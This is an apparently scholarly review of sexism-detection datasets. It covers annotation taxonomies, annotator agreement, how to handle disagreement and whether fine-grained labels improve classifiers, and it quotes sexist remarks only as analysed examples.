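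Samory and colleagues' codebook would probably put both sentences under stereotypes and comparisons, with civil phrasing, which would merge Jha and Mamidi's two opposite classes into one.

### Why the labels can't simply be pooled

Renaming the competition's categories won't convert its labels to the Reddit scheme. One of its examples of "discredit" is a tweet that calls the actress Asia Argento brainless and a bitch. Under the Reddit scheme, that tweet could be a pejorative, derogation and a gendered personal attack at once. Another "discredit" tweet might contain only a slur. The label doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone would have to reread all 1,155 English tweets in the category to convert them.

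Categories with the same name can also cover different speech. Guest and colleagues' derogation includes implicit abuse, while Kirk and colleagues limit derogation to explicit abuse and put subtle sexism under animosity. If a researcher combined the two "derogation" classes, 64% of the labels from Guest and colleagues' Reddit data would be of a kind that Kirk and colleagues put elsewhere. A classifier would then be trained on similar remarks labelled as derogation in one dataset and as animosity in the other.

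Datasets with one label per post lose information that others keep. Cutting Guest and colleagues' misogynistic entries to one label each would discard roughly a quarter of the labels. Keeping them all creates a different problem if a researcher merges them with Kirk and colleagues' data, where a comment labelled "descriptive attack" may also contain a slur that has no label of its own. If the researcher treats every missing label as a "no", the classifier learns that such a comment contains no slur.

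A missing category also causes errors in the yes-or-no label. Posts about cherishing women are labeled sexist in Jha and Mamidi's corpus but possibly "none of the categories" in the Reddit data, so a detector trained on both could get opposite labels for nearly the same sentence.

Some of the datasets share tweets. Talat and Hovy labelled a set of tweets sexist, Jha and Mamidi reused them as "hostile", and Samory and colleagues relabelled 678 of them, finding 400 not sexist. Pooling all three datasets without checking for duplicates would include some tweets several times with contradictory labels. If copies of a tweet were in both the training set and the test set, the detector's score would be too high.

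Parikh and colleagues' accounts are a poor match for the other datasets because they are texts about sexism, mostly by people objecting to it, while the other datasets label texts that are themselves sexist. A detector trained on these accounts as examples of sexist speech could learn to flag women who describe what happened to them. According to Zeinert and colleagues, a French corpus by Chiril and colleagues (2020) deals with this by giving reports of sexism their own category, separate from sexist remarks addressed to women or made about them.

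### Attempts to line the schemes up

When Kirk and colleagues designed their taxonomy, they compared seven earlier ones by how they were built, what they covered and how they arranged their categories. They found clear inconsistencies in the definitions of sexism and misogyny. Zeinert and colleagues' "misogyny", for instance, was in practice very close to Kirk and colleagues' broad "sexism". Most of the earlier schemes were also flat lists with no stated relationship between the categories, so they could not be matched at a higher level.

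Reducing the labels to yes or no works to some extent. Kirk and colleagues trained a classifier on seven pooled datasets, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.80 on a held-out tenth of the data. Because those test posts came from the same seven datasets, the score doesn't show how well the classifier would handle posts from elsewhere.

Zeinert and colleagues tried to map a single category, neosexism, onto the Reddit scheme. They judged that neosexist posts would most likely fall under implicit misogynistic treatment, because that category's "disrespectful actions" include saying that women should be controlled. They also noted that this doesn't cover posts that deny discrimination exists, and that annotators might not count such posts as misogynistic at all. Neosexism is about two-thirds of the misogyny in their data, so much of the Danish dataset might have no counterpart in the Reddit one.

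The Danish team's experiment with translated tweets gives a rough idea of how well labels carry over between datasets that share most of their categories. To add more examples of misogyny to their own data, the team ran 960 English posts from one of the 2018 competitions through translation services and had their annotators correct the results. The annotators changed the wording of 877 posts and the labels of 224. Copying the original labels would therefore have left 23% of the posts mislabelled by the team's standards, though some of the label changes may reflect meaning lost in translation.

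Relabelling old posts under a single codebook, as Samory and colleagues did, avoids the need to convert categories. It can also be cheap: five judgements on each of 4,078 texts, at 6 cents per judgement, cost about $1,220 before fees and the cost of screening workers. But the new labels will miss what the new annotators fail to recognise. Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers were weakest on benevolent sexism, the kind most often lost when a dataset is converted from one scheme to another.

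## Can annotators agree on the sub-categories?

Annotators agree less often on the kind of sexism than on whether a post is sexist at all, and in several datasets they agree only moderately on whether it is sexist. Deligianni and colleagues point out that 85% of the disagreements in Talat and Hovy's 2016 dataset of tweets concerned sexism. Talat and Hovy attributed these to differences of opinion about what sexism is. The dataset has more sexist tweets than racist ones, which explains some of the imbalance but probably not all of it. It has only one label for sexism, so the annotators were disagreeing about whether a tweet was sexist, not about the kind of sexism.

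### Why finer labels strain agreement

A yes-or-no label gives annotators one pair of options to confuse, and each added category forms a new pair with every existing one. Five kinds of misogyny plus "not misogynistic" make 15 pairs, and the eleven finer categories of Kirk and colleagues plus "not sexist" make 66.

Annotators can easily tell most of these pairs apart, such as death threats and backhanded compliments, but neighbouring categories are harder. Kirk and colleagues separate threats of harm ("I'll hit her") from incitement ("somebody should hit her"), and "she needs a slap" could be read as either.

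Some posts also belong in two categories. "Shut up, you stupid cow, or I'll come and find you" is both an insult and a threat. The 2018 Evalita competition used the five categories of Anzovino and colleagues and allowed only one label per tweet. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* explains that the wording of different categories overlaps so much that choosing between them is highly subjective.

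Annotators get little practice with rare categories, and rarity also lowers kappa. Kirk and colleagues found 80 threats of harm among 20,000 comments. Three of the 19 annotators read each comment, so if all 19 shared the work equally, each saw about a dozen threats over two months.

### Agreement on the binary label and on the categories

The Evalita organisers had six experts label the tweets. For the English tweets, agreement was 0.81 on whether a tweet was misogynistic and 0.45 on its category. The number of categories can't fully explain the drop, because agreement was only 0.49 on the target, which had just two options, a particular person or women in general. The Italian figures were higher throughout. The organisers do not name the measure they used. Anzovino and colleagues' corpus has the same categories, and Deligianni and colleagues describe its agreement as moderate on the binary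 label and low on the categories.

The available agreement figures for the comments that Kirk and colleagues collected are percentages of comments, not kappas. *RA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to detect sexism, reports that annotators split two to one on whether 22% of the comments were sexist. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports agreement on the finer categories in the test set. All three annotators chose the same category for 33% of the comments labelled as casual use of slurs, the highest share for any of the eleven categories. They never all agreed on a threat of harm, though the test set has only 16. Nine of these had partial disagreement, presumably two annotators against one, and it seems that no two annotators chose the same category for the other seven. Some of these disagreements may come from annotators who thought a comment wasn't sexist and so gave it no category.

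Kirk and colleagues sent every disagreement about the binary label to an expert, but they accepted a category label if two of the three annotators chose it. Many of the released category labels therefore have the support of only two annotators.

Zeinert and colleagues calculated kappa for the upper levels of their Danish scheme: 0.58 for abusive or not, 0.54 for the target and 0.54 for misogynistic or not. They give no kappa for the six types of misogyny. They also report a figure of about 0.7, but this is the average share of matching labels per post, with no correction for chance. If two annotators both call a post abusive but disagree on its target, they score 0.5.

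*SWSR* (2021), which describes the Chinese dataset of Sina Weibo posts, reports agreement of 82.3% on the binary label and 76.8% on the category. The paper calls these figures Cohen's kappa, but they are probably percentages of raw agreement, because it lists 71.8% for the sexist class and 96.1% for the non-sexist class. With only two classes, kappa would be the same for both.

| Dataset | Measure | Sexist or misogynistic? | Which kind? |
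|---|---|---|---|
| Evalita 2018, English | Not named | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Evalita 2018, Italian | Not named | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Guest and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa, one per category | 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Zeinert and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 | None given |
| Kirk and colleagues | Share of comments with unanimous labels | 78% | 0% to 33%, by category |
| *SWSR* | Probably raw agreement | 82.3% | 76.8% |

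Agreement is lower on the categories than on the binary label, except for the pejoratives of Guest and colleagues, which annotators recognised more consistently than misogyny as a whole. Comparing figures between rows is much riskier than comparing them within a row, even where both rows use kappa, because teams can calculate agreement on categories over different sets of posts.

A paper that reports agreement only across all posts can make the sub-categories look much easier to apply than they are. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts and agree that 900 are harmless and 100 are misogynistic. They then sort the 100 into five equally common categories and choose the same category for only 50. Their agreement is 95% (kappa 0.73) across all 1,000 posts, but 50% (kappa 0.38) across the 100 misogynistic ones.

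### Crowdworkers, trained annotators and people with experience of abuse

Crowdworkers labelled 16 of the 63 resources in Abercrombie and colleagues' 2023 review, and people in universities, from undergraduates to the researchers themselves, labelled 19. Only nine resources come with a reasonably full description of the annotators. Papers often call their annotators "experts", but the word can mean gender studies students, experienced moderators or anyone the team has trained.

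Crowdworkers can agree very poorly. For their relabelling study, Jiang and colleagues hired 43 people in the United Kingdom through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers used parts of the original instructions to label 1,600 texts, 1,200 from Kirk and colleagues and 400 from Guest and colleagues. They answered only the binary question, and up to 23 people judged each text. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa but allows for missing answers, was 0.02, almost exactly what chance would produce.

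The majority vote matched the original labels on 70.8% of texts. Answering "no" every time would have matched 78%, the share of texts originally labeled harmless. Careless work may explain part of the low agreement, although all the workers had approval ratings of at least 98% on earlier tasks. Crowdwork doesn't always fail, though. Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers made few mistakes on questionnaire statements with known answers.

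Several crowdworkers together may be more reliable than one. Zeinert and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Talat, who compared amateurs with experts, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, and found the amateurs' labels competitive when several of them agreed. But accepting only unanimous amateur labels leaves out the posts on which the amateurs split, which are likely to include the subtle ones.

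Kirk and colleagues rejected crowdwork after pilots because the labels were markedly worse and less consistent than those of trained annotators. The trained annotators still made mistakes. Of the 24 comments that Kirk and colleagues later judged mislabelled, 17 were sexist comments that the annotators had missed. The annotators also had trouble telling criticism of one woman from claims about all women, and wrongly marked "This woman is just stupid" as sexist. Kirk and colleagues considered nine of the 24 to be grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could change the label.

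The case for hiring annotators who have suffered abuse rests on standpoint theory, the view that lived experience lets people see things that others miss. Abercrombie et al. argue that such annotators may be the only ones able to recognise subtle abuse such as stereotypes. They found only one resource whose creators reported whether the annotators had been victims of online abuse. Guest et al. and Kirk et al. also recorded their annotators' experiences, so there are at least three, which is still very few. We can't tell from any of these datasets how much experience helps. The annotators for Kirk et al., for instance, were all women and all carefully trained, so we can't tell from their labels which of these factors mattered.

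Annotators' attitudes seem to matter. Jiang and colleagues gave their crowdworkers three psychological questionnaires. Workers were less likely to label a text sexist if they scored high on hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism disadvantages men, or on social dominance, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Workers who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to label a text sexist, but very high scorers showed no significant effect, which is odd if the attitude itself is the cause. With 43 people divided into several bands on each questionnaire, each result depends on a few workers. Men and women did not differ significantly once Jiang and colleagues corrected for testing several factors at once.

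Hettiachchi and colleagues, who also studied crowdworkers, found a similar pattern. Workers with lower scores for benevolent sexism agreed more with expert annotators.

### Do the categories make annotators guess at intent?

Deligianni and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the categories. They object that Anzovino and colleagues, and the teams that built on their scheme, define misogyny by what a speaker wants to achieve, such as discrediting a woman or derailing a conversation. An annotator who sees only the text then has to guess the writer's aim. Such a definition can also miss unintentional misogyny. Many people begin a sexist remark with "I'm not sexist, but" and may well believe it.

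They propose that annotators look for beliefs instead. Their guidelines describe hostile and benevolent sexism and several other ideas from psychology:

- Gender essentialism holds that men and women differ by nature, for instance that men are born cleverer.
- Post-feminism is the claim that women have already achieved equality.
- Backlash is the claim that men are now the oppressed sex.
- Toxic masculinity enforces strict gender roles, as in "Real men don't cry."
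- Gendered racism covers stereotypes such as the angry Black woman.

Someone might reply to a post about violence against women with "More men than women die by suicide." Under the Evalita definitions, this reply is derailing if the writer wants to change the subject, so the annotator has to guess the writer's intent. Deligianni and colleagues would label it harmless because it states a fact, but misogynistic if the writer added that feminism was to blame, whatever the writer's purpose.

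Annotators who look for beliefs still have to do some guessing. Zeinert and colleagues list the author's intention, including irony and jokes, among the hardest things their annotators had to judge. One of their examples is a Danish post that reads, in English, "Haha! Companies in Denmark: We will never hire a woman again ...". The writer may share this attitude or be mocking it, and the annotator has to decide which. Beliefs also overlap. Deligianni and colleagues say that people often combine post-feminism with backlash, so an annotator who could choose only one would face the same difficulty as with an insulting threat.

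Kirk and colleagues tried to avoid categories based on motive, but their annotators still seldom agreed unanimously on the finer categories. The category with the most agreement, casual use of slurs, does depend on motive. Slurs are easy to spot, which may affect agreement more than whether the definition mentions intent.

Deligianni and colleagues tested their guidelines on Reddit posts. Two students and a lab assistant each labelled 100 posts a week for four weeks, without knowing which forum a post came from. Two of the three annotators labelled each post. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, excluding the first week, which counted as training.

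That is higher than the 0.48 that Guest and colleagues reported, but it measures agreement between pairs of raters on a binary label. The annotators did not have to say which belief a post expressed, so the result doesn't show that belief-based categories are easier to agree on than other sub-categories.

The two kappas are also hard to compare because 43% of the new posts were misogynistic, while misogyny was much rarer in Guest and colleagues' data. That rarity would lower their kappa. A fairer test would have the same people label the same posts under both sets of guidelines. Deligianni and colleagues compared the two sets of guidelines, but they used language models to do the labelling.

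Another way to make agreement easier is to have annotators rate how severe a post is instead of what kind it is. In *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), annotators rated 6,600 comments from 0 (not misogynistic) to 4. The team scored disagreements by the distance between ratings, so a 2 against a 3 counted less than a 1 against a 4, and discussed the posts with high disagreement scores. Severity ratings suit a moderator who wants to see the worst posts first, but they don't show whether a post rated 3 is a threat or a vicious stereotype.

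### Keeping the disagreement

Most teams reduce the annotators' answers to one label per post. Wang and colleagues found that, of the 135 hate-speech datasets they examined, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra annotators and eight held meetings. Nine dropped the posts that annotators disagreed on, which removes the hardest cases and makes the task look easier than it is.

A dataset that includes every annotator's labels lets other researchers study the disagreement. Of the 63 resources, Abercrombie and colleagues counted only six that had released these labels. The count is probably slightly low, since Guest and colleagues and the 2023 edition of EXIST, the yearly competition in detecting sexism, also released theirs.

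EXIST is the most developed attempt to use annotators' disagreement as information, which its organisers call learning with disagreement. Six people label each post, one man and one woman from each of the age groups 18 to 22, 23 to 45, and 46 or older. Each person decides whether the post is sexist, and those who say yes choose one or more of five categories: ideology and inequality, stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, and misogyny and non-sexual violence.

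Suppose four of the six annotators call a post sexist. Two of them choose stereotyping, one chooses objectification and one chooses both. The shares are then 0.67 (4/6) for sexism, 0.50 for stereotyping and 0.33 for objectification. Teams can submit probabilities, which the organisers score on how closely they match these shares. A system that gives the post a 99% probability of being sexist scores worse than one that gives it 70%, although both would be right under a majority vote. Teams can also submit single answers, which the organisers score separately.

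Six labels also show finer degrees of agreement than three. As *RA-DPO* points out, three annotators answering yes or no can only be unanimous or split two to one. Six can be unanimous or split five to one, four to two, or three to three.

*RA-DPO* tests whether knowing how much annotators agreed helps a detector decide which posts to leave to a person. The detector answers only half the posts, chosen either by how much the annotators actually agreed or by how much a second model predicted they would. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on EXIST's 2023 data, actual agreement worked better in all but one of the versions tested. On Kirk and colleagues' comments, which had only three annotators and labels settled by experts, predicted agreement usually did as well or better.

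A platform doesn't have six annotators for every new post, so it would have to predict how much they would agree. On EXIST, predicted and actual agreement had a correlation of only 0.35, so the predictions explained about an eighth of the variation. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who the annotators are, or on chance, rather than on anything a model can find in the text.

### Should every annotator's view count equally?

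Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object to treating sexism as a matter of individual opinion. They distinguish it from offence, which only the person offended can know. Whether a remark is sexist depends on whether it relies on a stereotype. Stereotypes are shared within a culture, and researchers can list them. "Women need to be protected" offends few people but presents women as weak, so in their view it is sexist even if most annotators like the sentiment.

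On this account, an annotator who says the sentence isn't sexist has made a mistake, and averaging that answer with the others builds the mistake into the data. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling offence and sexism separately and asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype. They would also recruit people with relevant experience or expertise, and let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge a post.

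The questionnaire results of Jiang and colleagues give the objection some support. If people who resent feminism are less likely to see sexism, a split vote may reflect their prejudice. Suppose three of six annotators call "Women have it easier than men these days" sexist. The resulting value of 0.5 could mean that the sentence is borderline, or that the other three agree with it. Balancing annotators by gender and age, as EXIST does, doesn't remove this ambiguity, because attitudes vary within each gender and age group.

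Those who favour keeping each annotator's labels can reply that publishing an answer doesn't endorse it. Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves want to give extra weight to a minority who recognise misogyny when the majority doesn't, but researchers can't identify that minority if a dataset contains only the majority's verdict. Kirk and colleagues publish a single final label for each comment along with each annotator's answers and ID number, so other researchers can weight the annotators differently.

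It is also unclear whose answers should count for more. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that belonging to the targeted group isn't always enough, and that a team may be unable to recruit, or even identify, the right people for every post. Deligianni and colleagues warn that women can also hold sexist beliefs about women. Kirk and colleagues gave their annotators strict guidelines, but accept that people may legitimately disagree about where sexism begins, and that their own line reflects mainly Western, English-speaking views.

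Wang and colleagues would decide whether to merge annotators' answers based on what the data is for. A team studying how opinions vary would lose that variation by merging the answers, while a team building a detector to enforce one rule needs a final label for each post. The second team can still use the separate answers to find the categories that its annotators couldn't apply consistently, and then rewrite or merge those categories.

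## Do sub-category labels help a trained classifier?

Sub-category labels could help a trained classifier name the kind of sexism in a post, decide more accurately whether a post is sexist at all, or cope better with posts from a new source. Classifiers can learn to name the common kinds, but their results on the rare ones are unreliable. Few researchers have tested whether finer labels improve the yes-or-no decision, and hardly any have tested whether they help with posts from new sources.

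### Naming the kind of sexism

The competition run by Kirk and colleagues had a separate task for each level of their labels: sexist or not, four categories of sexism, and eleven finer sub-categories. The final rankings list 84 teams for the first task, 69 for the second and 63 for the third, and a different team won each one.

Researchers have kept using the data since then. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reported gains from adding training text written by a language model. *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) combined a small trained classifier with larger language models that handle the uncertain cases. The table gives macro F1 on the competition's test set.

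| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.451 | 0.241 | 0.063 |
| Organisers' best baseline, 2023 | 0.824 | 0.593 | 0.317 |
| Median team, 2023 | 0.832 | 0.619 | 0.423 |
| Best team on each task, 2023 | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| *Explaining Matters*, best version for each task | 0.882 | 0.728 | 0.602 |
| Alajmi and Pergola | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.590 |

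Scores fall as the categories get finer, but the score expected from random guessing falls too. A macro F1 of 0.56 on eleven categories is about nine times what guessing achieves, so the winning classifier had learned a good deal about the differences between them. It was still far too unreliable to label comments without human review.

Both category tasks were also easier than the job a platform faces, because they used only the 970 test comments that annotators had already found to be sexist. A platform has to find those comments first. If a detector finds 80% of the sexist comments and then names the right category for 70% of those, it correctly labels only 56% of all the sexist comments. It also gives categories to the harmless comments it flags by mistake.

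Kirk and colleagues found that the ten best systems seldom mistook threats for anything else but often confused derogation with animosity. Among the finer categories, the systems confused negative claims about women with claims about natural differences between the sexes, and slurs meant as attacks with slurs used casually. The categories in each pair share much of their vocabulary. Systems also wrongly choose the two largest categories more often because of their size, and Kirk and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from that of shared vocabulary.

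Evidence from other data is less clear. Systems in the 2018 Evalita competition also had to predict a category, but a low score there could be due as much to the shift in category proportions between the English training and test sets as to a weak classifier. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) found that large language models could compete with human annotators at recognising subtle kinds of sexism in video, but struggled when the images conveyed several kinds at once.

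### Using definitions to write training examples

A classifier has very few examples of the rarest categories to learn from. The competition's training set has 56 threats of harm and 47 condescending explanations. *Explaining Matters* tested whether a language model could help by writing more examples.

The researchers chose five rare categories: threats of harm, dehumanising attacks, backhanded compliments, condescending explanations, and support for the mistreatment of individual women. They gave GPT-4o each training comment in these categories, along with the category's definition, and asked for three variations that kept the sexist meaning and sounded like posts on Reddit or Gab. This produced 1,326 new comments, including 168 based on the 56 threats. The researchers then trained several models on the old and new comments and had them vote, with Mistral-7B, a small open model, settling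 ties.

They also ran a version in which GPT-4o wrote variations without seeing the definitions. This shows how much the definitions themselves contributed.

| Training comments | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments only | 0.860 | 0.703 | 0.521 |
| With variations written without definitions | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| With variations written from definitions | 0.877 | 0.728 | 0.602 |

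On the eleven categories, the extra text added about four points and the definitions added another four. The definitions made no difference on the yes-or-no task. The gain from the definitions on the categories is good evidence that a carefully written taxonomy is useful even before anyone labels more posts, since its definitions can guide a model that writes examples.

The last row reports the better of two settings for each task, one in which GPT-4o wrote text for the five rare categories and one in which it wrote text for all eleven. With text for all eleven, definitions raised the eleven-way score only from 0.536 to 0.561. If the researchers chose between the settings after seeing the test scores, the last row's figures are somewhat too high.

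The paper's summary reports gains of 1.5 points on the yes-or-no task and 4.1 points on the eleven categories. The 4.1-point gain is over the best 2023 team, 0.602 against 0.561. The 1.5-point gain doesn't match the paper's own results, in which the best yes-or-no score is 0.882 and the 2023 winner's is 0.875, a gain of 0.7 points. The 0.882 score also came from a different method, which doesn't depend on the definitions of the eleven categories. A language model analysed the tone, stereotypes and likely intent of each training comment that an earlier classifier had got wrong, and the researchers attached the analysis to the comment.

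### Why scores on rare categories jump around

A few posts in a rare category can change the macro F1 score. A gain of 4.1 points averaged over eleven categories adds up to about 45 points, so one rare category could account for all of it if its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

Alajmi and Pergola had a similar result. They trained a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, as a classifier on labelled posts. When its prediction for a post is uncertain, larger models take roles such as linguist, psychologist and victim of sexism and debate the post, and then another model decides. The debates raised the eleven-way score from 0.419 to 0.590.

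Two categories account for about five-sixths of that rise. F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.93 on condescending explanations (14 test comments) and from 0.23 to 0.97 on backhanded compliments (18 comments). It fell from 0.41 to 0.19 on support for the mistreatment of individual women (21 comments).

The two high scores imply that the system found all 32 comments and raised only three false alarms. That is surprising, because people found these categories very hard. According to *Explaining Matters*, the three annotators chose three different labels for 15 of the 18 backhanded compliments. Alajmi and Pergola may be right to attribute the result to the range of perspectives in the debate, but a near-perfect score on comments that divided the annotators needs replication by another team, preferably on more than 32 comments.

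Guest and colleagues' Reddit data would be even harder to use, because an 80/20 split leaves only seven gendered personal attacks for testing. Each one changes recall by 14 percentage points. If a classifier found five of the seven, its recall would be 71%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) of roughly 36% to 92%. In the long run, it might miss nearly two-thirds of such attacks or fewer than one in ten, and another classifier that found only three of the seven might be just as good.

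Measuring recall for a category to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 test cases. With an 80/20 split, that means about 500 labelled posts in each category. Gendered personal attacks made up 35 of about 6,400 Reddit entries, so a team sampling the same way would have to label roughly 90,000 entries to find 500. Only four of the eleven categories in Kirk and colleagues' test set have 100 comments or more, although their dataset is one of the largest in the field.

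Training adds another source of chance variation, because a model begins with random values. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice on sexist memes, changing only the random starting point. On about 400 held-out memes, macro F1 for the five categories was 0.40 in one run and 0.45 in the other, while F1 for recognising sexist memes only changed from 0.75 to 0.74. Unless researchers repeat the training several times, a new method's four-point gain over an old one on rare categories may therefore be due to chance.

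In 2020, Vidgen and Derczynski called it an open question whether detailed categories help machine learning at all. They argued that a complex taxonomy suits a classifier only if each category has enough examples and annotators can tell the categories apart consistently. In the competition data, the larger categories have enough examples, but it is doubtful that annotators could tell most of them apart consistently. Inconsistent labels give a classifier conflicting signals about where one category ends and the next begins.

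### Why finer labels might improve the yes-or-no decision

Sub-category labels may help even a classifier that only has to decide whether a post is sexist, because sexist posts vary so much. "I'll kill any women that talks back to me" and "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" have almost nothing in common except that both are about women. The first resembles other threats, and the second resembles ordinary compliments. A classifier that treats them as one class may learn only what most of the class shares, such as insults near the word "women", and miss the rest. Vidgen and Derczynski describe this risk as variation within a class. Finer labels train the classifier to look for several kinds of sexism.

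The errors in the 2023 competition are consistent with this. About 100 sexist test comments got past all ten of the best systems. Kirk and colleagues report what share of these misses fell in each category, and dividing by the category's size gives a miss rate.

| Category | Training comments | Test comments | Missed by all ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 333 | 94 | about 17% |
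| Animosity | 1,165 | 333 | about 12% |
| Threats | 310 | 89 | about 10% |
| Derogation | 1,590 | 454 | about 8% |

The systems missed derogation least often, and it is both the most common category and an explicit one. They missed prejudiced discussion, such as excusing discrimination, about twice as often, and it often contains no insult. The number of examples can't fully explain these differences, because the systems missed animosity slightly more often than threats even though it has almost four times as many training comments. Finer labels might focus a model on the subtle kinds, but they don't add examples of them.

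### How to train on both kinds of label

The usual method is multi-task training, in which one model learns several related tasks at once. The model has a shared part that reads the post and a separate output for each task. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. With two tasks, the combined loss is

L = L_binary + w × L_category

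where w is a weight that sets how much the categories count. If w is 0, the model learns only the yes-or-no task.

Suppose a comment is a threat, and the model gives it a 60% probability of being sexist and, if it is sexist, a 20% probability of being a threat. The standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so L_binary is 0.51 and L_category is 1.61. With w at 0.5, the total loss is 0.51 + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 1.32. Most of this comes from the category, so training pushes the shared part of the model to detect the features that distinguish threats. The yes-or-no output also uses the shared part, so it may benefit.

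Fasulo and colleagues' system for memes is a recent example. A Google model turns each meme, text and picture together, into a list of 768 numbers. A small network then predicts whether the meme is sexist, whether it endorses or condemns sexism, and which of five categories it belongs to. Harmless memes have no category, so the category loss excludes them. The system learns each task's weight during training instead of using weights chosen by hand, and this lowers the weight of a task whose loss stays high.

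In its last step, the system multiplies the probability that a meme is sexist by the probability that a sexist meme belongs to a given category. If the chance that a meme is sexist is 0.6 and the chance that a sexist meme is objectifying is 0.5, the chance that it is both is 0.3. This prevents the system from giving a meme a high probability for a category while calling it not sexist. The system came first in the category task at EXIST 2026, in the ranking that scored how well teams predicted the spread of annotators' answers, and fourth in the yes-or-no task. The researchers didn't train a version without the categories, so the ranking doesn't show whether the categories helped with the yes-or-no decision.

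When each post can have only one category, there is a simpler option. The classifier learns only the fine labels, with "not sexist" as one of them, and the builder adds up the probabilities of all the sexist ones. For example, a classifier might give a comment these probabilities:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Threat | 0.10 |
| Derogation | 0.20 |
| Animosity | 0.25 |
| Prejudiced discussion | 0.05 |
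| Not sexist | 0.40 |

"Not sexist" is the most likely single label because the probability that the comment is sexist is split among four labels. Those four add up to 0.60, so the detector should flag the comment. A detector that used only the top label would miss it.

Adding up the sub-category probabilities doesn't give the probability of misogyny when a post can have several categories, as in Guest and colleagues' scheme. A comment could have a probability of 0.7 for containing a pejorative and 0.6 for derogation, which add up to 1.3. The classifier then needs a separate yes-or-no output for misogyny, as in multi-task training.

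### Tests on sexist posts

A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same posts, once with only the yes-or-no labels and once with the sub-category labels added, and compare the yes-or-no scores over several runs. Few published studies of sexism or misogyny have run such a test, and the closest ones each differ from it in some way.

One team in the 2023 competition compared multi-task training with ordinary training on all three tasks. Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues (2023), in *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, used RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, which they had first trained further on unlabelled posts. They reported the following test scores:

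| Task | Best ordinary training | Best multi-task training | Extra labels in multi-task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.853 | 0.859 | Hate speech |
| Four categories | 0.636 | 0.658 | The eleven categories, plus two other sexism datasets |
| Eleven categories | 0.491 | 0.485 | The four categories, plus one other sexism dataset |

Chernyshev and colleagues say that training on the four-category and eleven-category tasks together improved results on both. This is the best direct evidence from sexist posts that finer labels can help with a coarser decision. But the coarser decision was a choice among four categories, and the best combination also included other datasets. For the yes-or-no task, they used helper tasks such as detecting hate speech and offensive language, and did not try the competition's own categories.

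The gain on the four categories is also uncertain. The version submitted to the competition did better than the one in the table on the team's own evaluation set, but it scored only 0.628 on the test set, below ordinary training. Its scores on different parts of the data ranged from 0.628 to 0.711.

*Explaining Matters* offers an indirect test by comparing new text written from category definitions with new text written without them. If knowing what each category covers helped a model recognise sexism in general, the definitions should have raised the yes-or-no score. They didn't do so consistently, lowering it by half a point with new text for five categories and raising it by half a point with new text for all eleven.

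Differences that small are hard to tell from chance. On 692 test posts from EXIST, *RA-DPO* reports an F1 of 0.826 for its best model, with a 95% interval of 0.797 to 0.855. The top six versions scored between 0.814 and 0.826 and were statistically tied. The competition's test set is almost six times larger, which would narrow the interval to about 1.2 points either way. Comparing two systems post by post can detect smaller differences, but a gain of half a point would still need careful checking.

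Many of the competition's top systems used multi-task training, including the winner of the yes-or-no task. But teams often combined it with other improvements, and Kirk and colleagues found that the choice of model affected scores more than the type of training. None of the large improvement since then, to 0.921, seems to come from sub-categories. Alajmi and Pergola had already reached 0.899 before adding the debates, by training on more than one dataset, giving rare classes more weight and adjusting the cut-off.

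### Evidence from image classification

Image-classification researchers have directly tested many times whether training on sub-category labels helps a classifier predict broader categories. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks on either broad labels, such as "dog" and "cat", or narrower ones, such as breeds, and scored both sets of networks on the broad labels.

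| Task | Trained on broad labels | Trained on fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| Dog or cat | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetable | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| Twenty broad classes of object | 85.04% | 85.05% |

Fine labels helped in three of these four cases and made no difference in the fourth. In those three, a network trained on fine labels with 40% of the images outperformed one trained on broad labels with all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a team short of money might do better to relabel its existing images than to collect more.

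In a later paper, *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues trained small networks on fine labels and added up the probabilities, as in the example above. Fine labels helped only when there were few training images for the size of the network. With more images, networks trained directly on the broad labels overtook them, because learning the fine distinctions was now holding the others back.

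How the fine classes were grouped into broad ones also mattered. A network separating animals from vehicles can look for legs or wheels and does not need to tell cats from dogs. In experiments by Pirovano and colleagues, fine labels never helped with this kind of grouping. Fine labels consistently helped in an artificial task that put cats and trucks in one class and dogs and cars in the other, where the network had to tell cats from dogs to get the broad class right.

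Misogyny detection has something in common with both tasks. Threats against women and backhanded compliments have little in common, and a detector must learn to tell each from similar but non-misogynistic text, such as threats against men and sincere compliments. That favours finer labels. But derogation and animosity are both sexist, so a detector that only has to label text as sexist or not gains nothing from telling them apart. That distinction was also one of the hardest for the competition's systems to learn.

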